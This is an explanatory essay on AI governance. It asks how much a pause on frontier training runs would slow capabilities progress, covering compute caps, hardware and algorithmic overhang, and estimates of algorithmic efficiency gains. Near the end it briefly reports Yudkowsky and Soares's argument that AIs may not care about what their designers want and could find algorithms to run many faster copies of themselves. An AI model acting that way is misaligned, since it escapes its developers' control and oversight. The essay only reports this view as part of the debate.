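# Would a pause in AI training also slow research on capabilities?

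## What would a pause stop, and what would it leave running?

A pause in AI training would halt the very large computing runs that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use to produce new models. People who worry about advanced AI have proposed such pauses since 2023, mostly to gain time for safety research, legislation and public debate about whether to continue developing it at all. The proposals usually target training because the largest runs need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which governments can track more easily than they can track ideas.

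But training runs are only one part of AI research. During a pause, researchers could still look for better methods, test them on small models and get more out of existing models. The more that work achieves, the less a pause delays progress. Suppose a pause lasts two years. If all progress depends on large training runs, the pause delays it by two years. If half the usual progress continues without them, the delay is one year, and the year's worth of progress made during the pause may arrive in a rush when training resumes. If research hardly slows, the pause does little more than delay some products.

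### How a frontier model comes about

A new model starts with an idea for a change, such as a different network design or a better way of filtering the training text. Some of this work is mathematics and needs hardly any computing. Researchers then train small models with and without the change and compare them. *Experiment compute* is the compute (arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP) used to test ideas rather than to train or run a product. *Algorithmic progress* is an improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same capability with less compute. Small tests miss some of these improvements. The benefit of a *scale-dependent innovation* grows with the size of the training run, so a researcher who tries it only on small models may discard it.

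The next stage is pretraining, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes as often taking the most computation and data. The developer feeds the model a vast amount of text, images or audio, and the model's internal numbers adjust until they capture the patterns in it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Epoch AI, a research group that gathers data on AI development, estimates that it took 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. A model's *training compute* is the number of operations that go into training it, and a *frontier training run* is a run at or near the largest scale so far.

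*Post-training* covers all the training after the first large run. Developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs such as correct answers to maths problems. Post-training takes a lot of human labour but usually much less compute than the first run. For o1 and OpenAI's other early reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, Epoch AI assumed that it took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the underlying model.

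Finally, the company wraps the model in software that lets it search the web, run code or keep notes, and puts it to use. *Inference compute* is the computing power a trained model uses when it runs, including for longer reasoning. Using more of it can improve the model's answers without changing the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and extra inference compute, while earlier ones came largely from bigger models and more data.

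Final training runs of released models account for a minority of research and development compute spending at the three companies with published estimates. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts their share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024 and, based on stock-market filings, at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest went on experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and models that the companies never released. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and another $1.8 billion on inference, so the final runs came to roughly 7% of the combined total.

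The OpenAI totals come from documents for investors that included projections for the last quarter of the year. They also measure spending, and because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, the final runs' share of actual operations is probably higher than their share of spending. A pause could have halted more than 9.6%, because some of the rehearsals and unreleased models may have been large too, or less, because the figure includes small models such as GPT-4o mini. Still, a developer that had to cancel its largest run would have kept most of its research budget and could have used the freed chips for experiments.

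### Three kinds of pause

In 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate about pausing AI. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the participants could not agree on even the basic meaning of "pause". This is partly because people use the word for at least three different policies.

A *training pause* halts frontier training runs but leaves other research legal. Anthropic imposed one on itself in November 2026, when it postponed pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Its smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

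A *compute cap* limits the operations or hardware that one training run or one developer may use. A cap on each run lets a developer train as many models below the limit as it can afford. A cap on all of a developer's hardware restricts research much more, because experiments, post-training and serving paying customers must then share the same limited chips, even if no single run is large.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) studied how governments could check compliance with a ceiling on each training run. They used the size of pretraining as a proxy for risk and left inference and post-training for possible later agreements. One mechanism they find promising is restricting data flow between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links and very slow external ones, which would be fast enough to send text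 to users but too slow for a training run spread over many groups.

Such a group could still do research. At the chip speed and highest utilisation that Denain and Wu assume, 128 chips perform about 1.1 × 10²³ operations in 30 days. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took roughly 90 to 440 times as many. The group therefore has far too little compute for a frontier training run, but it can train a small model and test whether an idea works at that size.

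Capability can also rise under a ceiling on training operations, because methods become more efficient. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, relative to a base year. If methods become three times as efficient, a run at the same ceiling produces a model that would have needed three times the operations in the base year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes a similar case. Because GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, a cap at the level of GPT-4.5 would have allowed it.

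The last kind, a *research restriction*, limits the search for better AI methods, however much compute that search uses. Lotz also reported a similar but much milder measure, Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable successors. A research restriction alone would not necessarily stop any large training run, because a developer could keep building bigger models with its existing methods.

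| Stage | Training pause | Compute cap | Research restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas and theory | Continue | Continue | Stop, as far as anyone can enforce the rule |
| Small experiments | Continue, perhaps with more chips | Continue; shrink if the cap covers all of a developer's hardware | Stop if they test new methods |
| Pretraining | Frontier runs stop, smaller ones continue | Continues up to the ceiling | Continues with known methods |
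| Post-training | Continues on existing models, unless the rule counts it as frontier training | Continues; may count towards the ceiling | Continues with known methods |
| Deployment and inference | Continue | Continue; a cap on all hardware limits them | Continue |

The row on post-training could change completely depending on how a rule is drafted. Denain and Wu count pretraining and post-training together as one final run. A rule that used their definition would cover a large reinforcement-learning run, but a rule that counted only pretraining would still allow post-training, which is how models have lately been improving.

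### Realised and latent capability

The claim that capabilities would stay flat during a pause is ambiguous. It could refer to *realised capability*, which is what existing models can do, or *latent capability*, which is what developers could build immediately if the restrictions ended.

The models in use can stay the same during a pause while the field learns how to make more capable ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a training pause lasts two years and nobody touches the existing models. In that time, researchers find methods that need a third of the compute for the same result, and chipmakers deliver enough hardware for runs four times as large as before. Realised capability has not changed, but on the day the pause ends, a developer can start a run with twelve times the effective compute of the last one. The gap between what the models in use can do and what the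 field knows how to make is called an *overhang* if it could close quickly once a pause ends.

*Pause For Thought* presents this as one of the main objections to a short pause, on the grounds that hardware would keep improving and that the lack of big models for testing new ideas might slow algorithmic progress only "very slightly". It is plausible that this lack would slow progress, but the essay gives no measurement to support "very slightly", and the size of the overhang depends heavily on how large the slowdown is. If researchers do need large models to discover better methods, the threefold gain in the example shrinks towards nothing and only the extra chips remain.

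Latent capability is also harder to know than realised capability, because nobody can test a model that hasn't been trained, and a method that looked good on small models may work less well on a large one. "At once" also overstates the speed, since pretraining alone takes weeks or months and a team that hasn't run anything at full scale for two years would have some debugging to do. Latent capability is therefore always an estimate, and the estimate gets less reliable the longer a pause lasts.

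Realised capability might also keep rising during a pause. The example assumed that nobody changes the existing models, but a training pause would not forbid this. Developers could go on post-training them, give them better software and let them reason for longer. They could also use distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation cannot directly improve the best models, because it needs a stronger model to copy, but that it spreads advanced abilities faster. The leading model might therefore stay the same during a pause while many others caught up with it.

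Restricting research instead of training would have roughly the opposite effect. Developers could still train larger models with known methods, so realised capability would rise, but latent capability would grow only as fast as the supply of chips and data.

Realised capability matters most to people worried about the misuse of models already on the market. For those worried about the months after a pause, or about a government secretly breaking the agreement, latent capability matters more because the first large training run afterwards would draw on it.

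### The open letter of March 2023

The best-known proposal for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank on the risks of powerful technologies. The Institute published it about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. The letter has more than 31,000 signatures.

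This was a training pause in the sense above. The letter states that it "does not mean a pause on AI development in general", and *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, explains that the pause would cover only frontier runs by the largest developers. Other research could continue, and people could keep using systems already on the market. The Future of Life Institute even wanted researchers to spend the time making existing systems more accurate and robust, among other things. Most people would count greater accuracy as a gain in capability, so the signatories were not asking for realised capability to stay flat.

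The letter refers to systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, while the FAQs refer to models "larger" than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute connected the two by arguing that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, and suggested that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. That was a reasonable approximation in early 2023, but it is a worse one after GPT-5, and pausing more powerful models and pausing larger runs now look like two different policies.

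According to *Pause For Thought*, most people expected the companies to need more than six months of preliminary work before their next big model, regardless of any pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. If so, OpenAI could have complied with the letter on GPT-5 without changing its plans, and spent the six months on the research that precedes training.

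Nobody paused. Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark, the Institute's co-founder, complained in MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023) that the companies were "still going full steam ahead". After a year, Aguirre wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that if anything they had sped up, with vast investments in infrastructure for even larger training runs. Because research and frontier training both continued, the episode cannot show how research would have fared if frontier training had stopped.

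## Who assumes that capabilities stay flat, and who disputes it?

Nobody had observed a general pause, so people who argued about one in 2023 had to rely on simple models of its effect. *Cruxes for overhang*, a post by Zach Stein-Perlman for the research group AI Impacts, contrasts two such models. In one, progress stops during the pause and then resumes at the old rate, so a one-year pause delays advanced AI by one year. In the other, developers quickly catch up after the pause to where they would have been without it, and the delay vanishes. Stein-Perlman thought the truth lay between the two but did not know where.

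The delay is one-for-one only if latent capability stays flat during the pause, meaning that developers can't build anything better at the end than they could at the start.

People also assume that capabilities stay flat when they claim that a pause would let safety research catch up. Suppose safety researchers need two years to learn how to control the best models that anyone could build today. A two-year pause gives them enough time only if developers still can't build anything more capable when it ends. If methods have improved by then, the researchers' solution may not work on the next models.

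How much this matters depends on when the pause starts. *Pause For Thought* describes the Surgical Pause, a proposal for the leading developers to stop just before they could build dangerous AI, because safety researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones. If China were two years behind, the West would pause for slightly less than two years. But a developer that stops that late may need only a better post-training method to make its AI dangerous. If the pause starts much earlier, methods can improve somewhat without making models dangerous, but safety researchers have weaker models to study.

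Some arguments against pausing also assume that capabilities stay flat. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger (2023) illustrated the usual worry about hardware overhang with an imagined five-year worldwide ban on all progress in AI capabilities. Chips would keep improving during the ban, and capabilities would jump when it ended. He found no comparable jumps in other technologies. Such a ban is far stricter than a training pause, which would let better methods accumulate along with better chips.

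### The debate of September 2023

The best-known contributors to the 2023 debate mostly did not expect capabilities to stay flat. In *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander expected a six-month pause to slow algorithms only very slightly. He also considered a much harsher rule, under which only heavily regulated companies could own a computer bigger than a laptop. He argued that if research kept its current pace, somebody would eventually be able to train a cutting-edge model on a laptop, even if that took decades. Expecting researchers to keep that pace for decades with only laptops is a stronger assumption than expecting them to keep it for six months with large clusters of chips.

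Alexander also tried an online forecasting tool that predicted the singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world beyond recognition, for 2040. When he changed the settings to severely limit everyone's computing power, the latest date he could get was 2070. Under the tool's assumptions, then, a severe compute shortage would delay the singularity by up to 30 years but not stop it.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a pause would backfire. *Pause For Thought* quotes her essay's predictions, which include developers exploiting loopholes by building models that stay under the legal limit but use their parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) more efficiently. Research would move to countries without a pause, and the pause would become harder to enforce as chips got cheaper. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every two and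 a half years, a 16-fold increase over a decade. Some of that increase would reach users during the pause, because cheaper chips let existing models work through more ideas before they answer. The rest would be available for training as soon as the pause ended.

Belrose also expected safety research to stall, because researchers would have no models better than GPT-4 to experiment on. This is a little at odds with the idea that capabilities research would continue, since capabilities researchers may also learn little from old models. Belrose could hold both views because the overhang she expected comes mainly from chips, which improve even without new ideas about algorithms. But anyone who expects such ideas to accumulate while safety research stalls has to explain the difference. One possible explanation is that researchers can measure an efficiency gain on a small model, whereas some dangerous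 behaviour may appear only in a very capable one. Supporters of a pause who expect safety research to flourish while capabilities stand still have to explain the opposite difference, and this explanation doesn't help them do so.

Stein-Perlman disputed Belrose's premise that a pause would have to end. He argued that some pauses could last until AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. If governments capped training runs slightly below the size needed for AGI, better algorithms and longer reasoning would close the remaining gap while the cap was in force. Developers would then never suddenly get access to a backlog of unused computing power. This would avoid a jump in capabilities, but only because capabilities would keep rising during the pause. The pause would delay AGI until developers found the missing algorithms.

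Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, accepted that algorithms might keep improving during a moratorium but still leaned towards one. His ideal pause would have covered algorithmic innovation and AI chip production as well as large training runs. But he thought a US law against training runs larger than existing ones would probably be good even if it did nothing about chips, algorithmic efficiency or post-training. It would show other countries how seriously the United States took the danger, and he hoped that enforcement and international agreement would follow. He thought a similar pause by executive order would be bad if it was likely to end with the next change of government, because it wouldn't last long enough. He had little confidence in either judgement, and he disclosed that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife,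 Anthropic's president.

Matthew Barnett was more worried that a pause would last too long. A longer pause would lead to a bigger jump in capabilities when it ended, and a government that expected this might prefer to extend the pause again. According to *Pause For Thought*, he thought an indefinite pause would either collapse and release the whole overhang or need ever harsher international pressure to survive. This was partly because he had the impression that algorithmic progress comes mostly from small-scale work, such as experiments inside companies and ideas that researchers post online. To stop that work, governments would have to police what most people regard as free speech. If he is wrong and good ideas usually need large experiments, an indefinite pause would be much easier to maintain.

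### Would a pause slow algorithms down or speed them up?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023) that a training pause might even make algorithms improve faster. He is unusual in doubting that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, will ever become capable enough to transform the world. He expects some other kind of algorithm to do that, and thinks that with the right one, a training run the size of GPT-4's or much smaller would be enough. In that case, the field is missing the right algorithm, and a limit on larger runs wouldn't stop researchers from looking for it.

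Byrnes also guessed that scaling and algorithmic work compete for effort, so that holding back scaling would speed up algorithmic work. He concluded that a pause on record-sized runs was probably good if dangerous AI would closely resemble today's language models, and probably counterproductive if it would need something quite different. In a June 2026 update, he basically stood by this but regretted the word "plateau", since language models may keep getting better at many things without acquiring the abilities he thinks they lack. He has kept most of his technical reasons to himself for fear that they would help someone build dangerous AI, which makes his central premise hard for others to assess.

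A reader objected that language models, even if they lead nowhere themselves, help researchers write code and share ideas faster, so a pause on better ones should slow all research, including the search for their replacement. Byrnes replied with a list of effects on both sides. A pause on scaling could slow algorithmic progress in these ways:

- AI assistants for programming and research would be worse than they would otherwise have become.
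- Researchers may be able to improve algorithms only by doing many runs of GPT-4's size or larger and seeing what happens.
- Developers might earn less and have less money to put back into research.

It could also speed algorithmic progress up:

- Large runs may distract people from working on algorithms.
- It would be cheaper to reach the frontier, so a wider range of researchers and companies would get there, and they would compete on the quality of their algorithms instead of on the size of their runs.

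Byrnes thought that on balance a pause would probably produce more algorithmic progress, but he was not very confident. He gave no numbers for any of the five effects, which could differ enormously in size.

A pause would leave researchers with their existing AI assistants but deny them better ones. How much this slows research depends on how much of the work the better assistants would have done. At the time of GPT-4, Byrnes put existing assistants in the same category as ordinary programming tools, but the loss grows as AI systems take over more of the research. Revenue looks less important, at least in a short pause, because customers can keep paying for existing models and the developer saves the cost of the cancelled training run.

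If OpenAI's 2024 spending is any guide, large training runs don't distract from research mainly by using up chips. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's final training runs took 9.6% of its research and development compute that year, so cancelling all of them would have left about 11% more for everything else. Large runs may take up a bigger share of senior staff's attention than of compute. Having more companies at the frontier could matter a great deal in a long pause but less in a short one, because a company that is catching up spends much of its time rediscovering what the leaders already know.

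In *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman doubted that developers who stopped scaling would get more done on algorithms. He guessed that scaling and algorithmic work don't really trade off. He found it "kind of plausible" that staff could switch from one to the other, but he had a vague sense that AI researchers are not that interchangeable, and he did not think money was holding the companies back. He also asked why companies weren't already making faster algorithmic progress if they easily could.

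A company in a race puts its people where they help most. If that is scaling, some work on algorithms goes undone until a pause makes scaling impossible. This is a reason to expect a pause to shift some effort to algorithms, though not necessarily enough to make up for the lost large training runs. Stein-Perlman added that some algorithmic improvements depend on scale, which extra staff could not replace.

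Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* asks whether algorithms would have improved more slowly without the large expansion of data centres. The historical record can't show this directly, because computing power grew while algorithms improved. Forethought therefore starts with a narrower question for which there is more data, which is whether past gains in pretraining depended more on extra compute or on better algorithms.

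### What an overhang requires

The overhang argument depends on three predictions: chips or ideas will accumulate during the pause, the pause will end, and developers will be able to use the backlog quickly. If any of these is false, capabilities will not jump.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay written in August 2023 and published later, disputes that much overhang would build up during a pause. Developers need chips, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, including software tools for large training runs and enough skilled people in one place. The essay argues that a pause would lower demand for all of these. Chipmakers would invest less in new designs and factories, investors would fund less research, and fewer people would enter the field. The essay concedes that a sharp jump in capabilities would be less surprising if a pause held back only one of these inputs while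 the others grew as before.

A reader of the essay replied with a calculation for a three-year pause. Three new generations of graphics cards, each four times as good as the last, would give 64 times as much computing power for the same money. Algorithms would improve by at least as much, bringing the combined gain to at least 4,096 times. If the largest developers also doubled their spending on a single training run every year, the first run after the pause would have about 32,000 times the effective compute of the last one before it.

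These rates are far too high. Nvidia has brought out a new generation of such cards roughly every two years, not every year. At Belrose's rate of one doubling every two and a half years, chips would improve by a factor of about 2.3 in three years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer design itself, have probably raised training efficiency by a factor of less than ten since 2018. That is about 30% a year, or a factor of 2.2 over three years. With the reader's figure for spending, the jump shrinks from a factor of 32,000 to about 40. The estimate leaves out several other kinds of algorithmic progress, such as methods for handling long texts, so 40 may well be too low. Still, this part of the argument is empirical, because people can measure how fast chips and algorithms improve.

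The growth in spending is harder to predict. The essay's author questioned whether developers would keep raising their budgets throughout a pause, and whether Nvidia's plans were independent of its biggest customers' demand. The reader replied that people also buy Nvidia's chips for video games and for running existing models. Final training runs were a small part of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, which supports the reader's point, at least for a pause that stops only the largest runs. But companies also order chips for the larger runs they expect to make in future, and a long pause would give them less reason to do so.

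Another reader agreed with the essay about a thorough pause on AI research, but not about the kind that governments might adopt. The reader guessed that about 90% of the overhang problem would remain if only the largest runs stopped. The distinction is a good one, because a training pause leaves most of the demand for chips and most of the research in place, which makes it the policy most likely to let a backlog build up.

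Whether the pause ends suddenly is mostly a political question. AI Impacts lists several ways a ceiling on training could disappear: it could expire, a new government could repeal it, a court could strike it down, or a rival country could make a frightening advance. Developers could also find a way around it. The backlog would be released gradually if the ceiling rose gradually, and not at all if it never lifted. Experiments on AI models won't settle the question, but counting how often governments have suddenly reversed similar rules can help a little.

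How fast developers could use a backlog is also an empirical question. Stein-Perlman suggested asking how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same compute in 2018 would have been, and what would go wrong if a company tried a run of 10²⁸ operations straight away. He expected such a run to go better if the company had done one a tenth of the size a year earlier, though he couldn't say how much better. Better models also bring in revenue, investment and talented staff, which speed up further progress, and a paused industry would miss some of that. Losing these resources and the experience from smaller runs makes a full catch-up less likely.

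*Against “argument from overhang risk”* adds that a jump in capabilities harms safety research only if it is faster than the progress it replaces. Suppose capabilities would normally rise by one point a year for ten years. Under the overhang argument, they instead stay at zero for nine years and gain all ten points in the last. If developers gain only three or four points that year, because each advance depends on the one before, safety researchers still have time to study the models in between. The author expected the last stretch before superhuman AI to take perhaps a couple of years without a pause. A pause would take away much of that time only if developers then worked through the backlog in months, or a year at most, and he thought this unlikely.

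Even then, one has to believe that gradual progress is safer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superhuman AI, reject this in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that Sam Altman cited overhang in 2023 as a reason for OpenAI to move fast, then rushed to build far more computing hardware. Their main objection is that nobody is close to knowing how to make AIs reliably care about what their designers want, and that building AIs as early as possible does not help solve this. They add that gradual growth in computing power can still lead to a sudden change, because an AI that needed a large share of the world's chips might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon made it possible to run a thousand faster, smarter AIs. They think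 there is plenty of room for such efficiency gains, since a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a human uses about as much as a large light bulb. If they are right about the room for improvement, a pause that stopped only large training runs would leave people free to look for the same algorithms.

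## How much progress would remain if training compute were frozen?

How long a training pause would delay AI depends on how much progress usually comes from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Researchers have to infer this split from records of past models, because developers have often introduced new methods and larger runs together.

### How researchers separate compute from algorithms

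Researchers calculate the growth of effective compute by multiplying the growth of training compute by the growth in efficiency. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If methods also became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow about fifteenfold a year.

Training compute is the easier of the two to measure. For a language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Many developers of open models publish both numbers, but outsiders have to estimate them for most closed models.

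To measure efficiency, researchers pick a level of performance and work out how much less compute newer models need to reach it. One way is to plot the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them, and fit a line through the points. This requires few assumptions, but the line is often based on only a handful of models. The alternative is to fit a statistical model to all the data, which uses more of the evidence but can give very wrong estimates if performance doesn't depend on compute and time as the researchers assumed.

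Both approaches count better training data as algorithmic progress. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, researcher Anson Ho suspects that data accounts for most of the gains, though he isn't sure the numbers support this. If he is right, much of the work could continue during a pause, because filtering text or paying experts to write it doesn't require a frontier training run.

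### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a known formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token:

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. A bigger model or more data reduces the loss, with diminishing returns. Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow every year, as if each model were larger and trained on more text than it actually was. The growth rate that best fits the measured losses is their estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress.

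"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, usually rounded to three. If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, better methods were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. Measured on a log scale, slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute came from the growth in actual compute.

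The formula wrongly treats all developers as equally efficient at any given time. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at MIT, argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and Ho concedes that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. A recalculation with newer data kept the central estimate at three times a year but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64 times.

Predicting text is also a narrow test, and most benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year. The paper then assumes a simple relationship:

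capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in one family share methods and data. Across the three families, k averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

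The estimated rate of progress from better methods depends heavily on k, which measures how much capability rises with compute and is based on only twelve models. If k is small, better methods must explain more of the improvement. Using Llama 2 alone gives a rate of 4 times a year, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1 to 50 times a year.

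Aaron Scher's estimate, which Epoch AI also lists, is higher still. He measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. This can be faster than progress at the frontier, because later developers can train on the earlier model's outputs and already know that the goal is achievable. Scher fitted trend lines to the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 at several levels of capability. On the median line, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average of the lines gave a factor of about 60.

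A critic objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. Their developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for weak methods, so a trend line that starts at one of these models would exaggerate later progress. Scher left both out and still got a median of 16-fold a year and an average of 44-fold, and the critic withdrew the objection. The critic also objected that estimates for different capability levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, which is harder to answer. Scher's own overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

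In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated that the methods all developers share improved 7.5-fold over the period, or about 3.4 times a year. They also attributed 80% to 90% of frontier performance to compute, which seems to leave much less room for methods. That figure is less useful here because compute at the top of their sample grew nearly 5,000-fold, when growth of fivefold a year would have produced about 13-fold. The increase was so large because the best early model in the sample was Llama 2 70B, although GPT-4 was already out.

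Comparisons of individual models give similar or lower rates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which suggests an efficiency gain of two to five times a year. Nanochat, a small open model, matches GPT-2 seven years later at 1/600 of the cost. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of 100 for methods and data, or 1.9 times a year.

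Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is a tenfold improvement a year, and he gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times. He adds that his guess might change from day to day.

### A two-year freeze

Suppose that training compute would normally grow fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. Effective compute would then rise 225-fold over two years. If training compute were frozen but methods kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still rise ninefold over the same period.

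The 9-fold gain under the freeze should be compared with the normal 225-fold gain on a log scale, because capability rises by roughly equal steps each time compute multiplies by the same factor. The logarithm of 9 is 41% of the logarithm of 225, so 41% of normal progress remains. Over two years, the field would make about 0.8 years' worth of progress, so the pause would delay it by about 1.2 years if nobody catches up afterwards.

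| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute after two years, frozen | Effective compute after two years, normal | Progress that remains | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times | 225 times | 41% | 1.2 years |
| 6 times | 36 times | 900 times | 53% | 0.9 years |
| 10 times | 100 times | 2,500 times | 59% | 0.8 years |
| 3 times normally, 1.7 times during the freeze | 3 times | 225 times | 20% | 1.6 years |

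The last row covers the possibility that the freeze slows work on methods. In that row, efficiency takes two years to triple instead of one.

Researchers disagree much more about the rate of algorithmic progress than about what it implies for a pause. At the bottom of Ho's range, with efficiency doubling every year, 30% of progress remains and the delay is 1.4 years. At the top, with a 50-fold gain every year, 71% remains and the delay is 0.6 years. These results also depend on how fast compute would have grown without a freeze. If shortages of money or electricity would have limited that growth to a doubling each year, a freeze would remove less, and 61% of progress would remain with efficiency tripling every year.

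The capability scale in the 2025 paper leads to a similar estimate. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year at fixed compute, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, compared with the usual 0.55. Two years at that rate would add slightly more than the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. This estimate comes from the same formula as the sixfold rate, so it isn't independent evidence for the 53% in the table.

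They also checked this without the formula, by following the best models that developers trained over time with about the same compute, at a series of compute levels. The median improvement was 0.4 units a year, though individual results ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 and each drew on only four to ten models. This is the closest thing in the record to a frozen training budget. However, the developers of those models could learn from much larger ones that other companies were training at the same time, and a general pause would gradually remove that advantage.

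### What it would cost to match the old frontier

Smaller developers could keep catching up with the best models during a freeze. Suppose the best model took 10²⁶ operations to train. If the compute needed to match it falls threefold a year, a developer could match the model after two years with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If it falls 60-fold a year, 2.8 × 10²² would be enough.

The group of 128 chips described earlier would need 75 years to train the original model. After two years of progress, it would need about eight years at the threefold rate, but only about a week at the 60-fold rate. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a government that wanted to keep such models out of reach would have to keep lowering its limit.

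A 3,600-fold fall in two years has a partial precedent. Mertens and colleagues studied the smallest models that scored 15%, a low score, on a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning. In roughly two years, the compute required fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included. But it is much easier to reach a low score on one test with little compute than to match the full range of a frontier model's abilities. Ho and colleagues caution that their own 2024 results are not compelling evidence that extremely small models can match much larger ones, now or in future. The rate of 60-fold a year is therefore better treated as a sign of how uncertain the trend is than as a forecast.

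### Post-training, tools and longer reasoning

The threefold rate covers only pretraining. The higher estimates include some gains from post-training, but Epoch AI notes that developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to work out a reliable trend.

A single technique can improve a model as much as a large increase in training compute. Epoch AI cites a 2023 study by Tom Davidson and others in which individual post-training improvements usually had the same effect as 5 to 30 times more training compute. It also estimates that the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to roughly 10 times more compute on tests of science and mathematics. For comparison, Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, was equivalent to about 7 times more compute, though the figure could be anywhere from 3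 to 46.

GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 without a larger training run. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI instead scaled up post-training on a smaller model, and GPT-5 scores 0.56 units higher than GPT-4.5, about a year's normal progress at the frontier. Part of that gain came from the switch from a non-reasoning model to a reasoning model, which developers can make only once.

If researchers find one more tenfold improvement in post-training during the two-year freeze, and pretraining improves at the threefold rate, effective compute rises 90-fold instead of ninefold. Researchers would probably have found the same improvement without a pause, in which case normal growth would have been 2,250-fold instead of 225-fold. The freeze then preserves 58% of normal progress, and the delay is about ten months instead of 14. Comparing the 90-fold rise with the old figure of 225 would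 give 83%, but that leaves the improvement out of normal growth.

Effective compute doesn't count inference compute, so it misses what a model gains from reasoning for longer or making several attempts. These gains could continue during a pause as long as developers could pay for them, and they have been getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it estimated that more efficient algorithms lowered the price about threefold a year.

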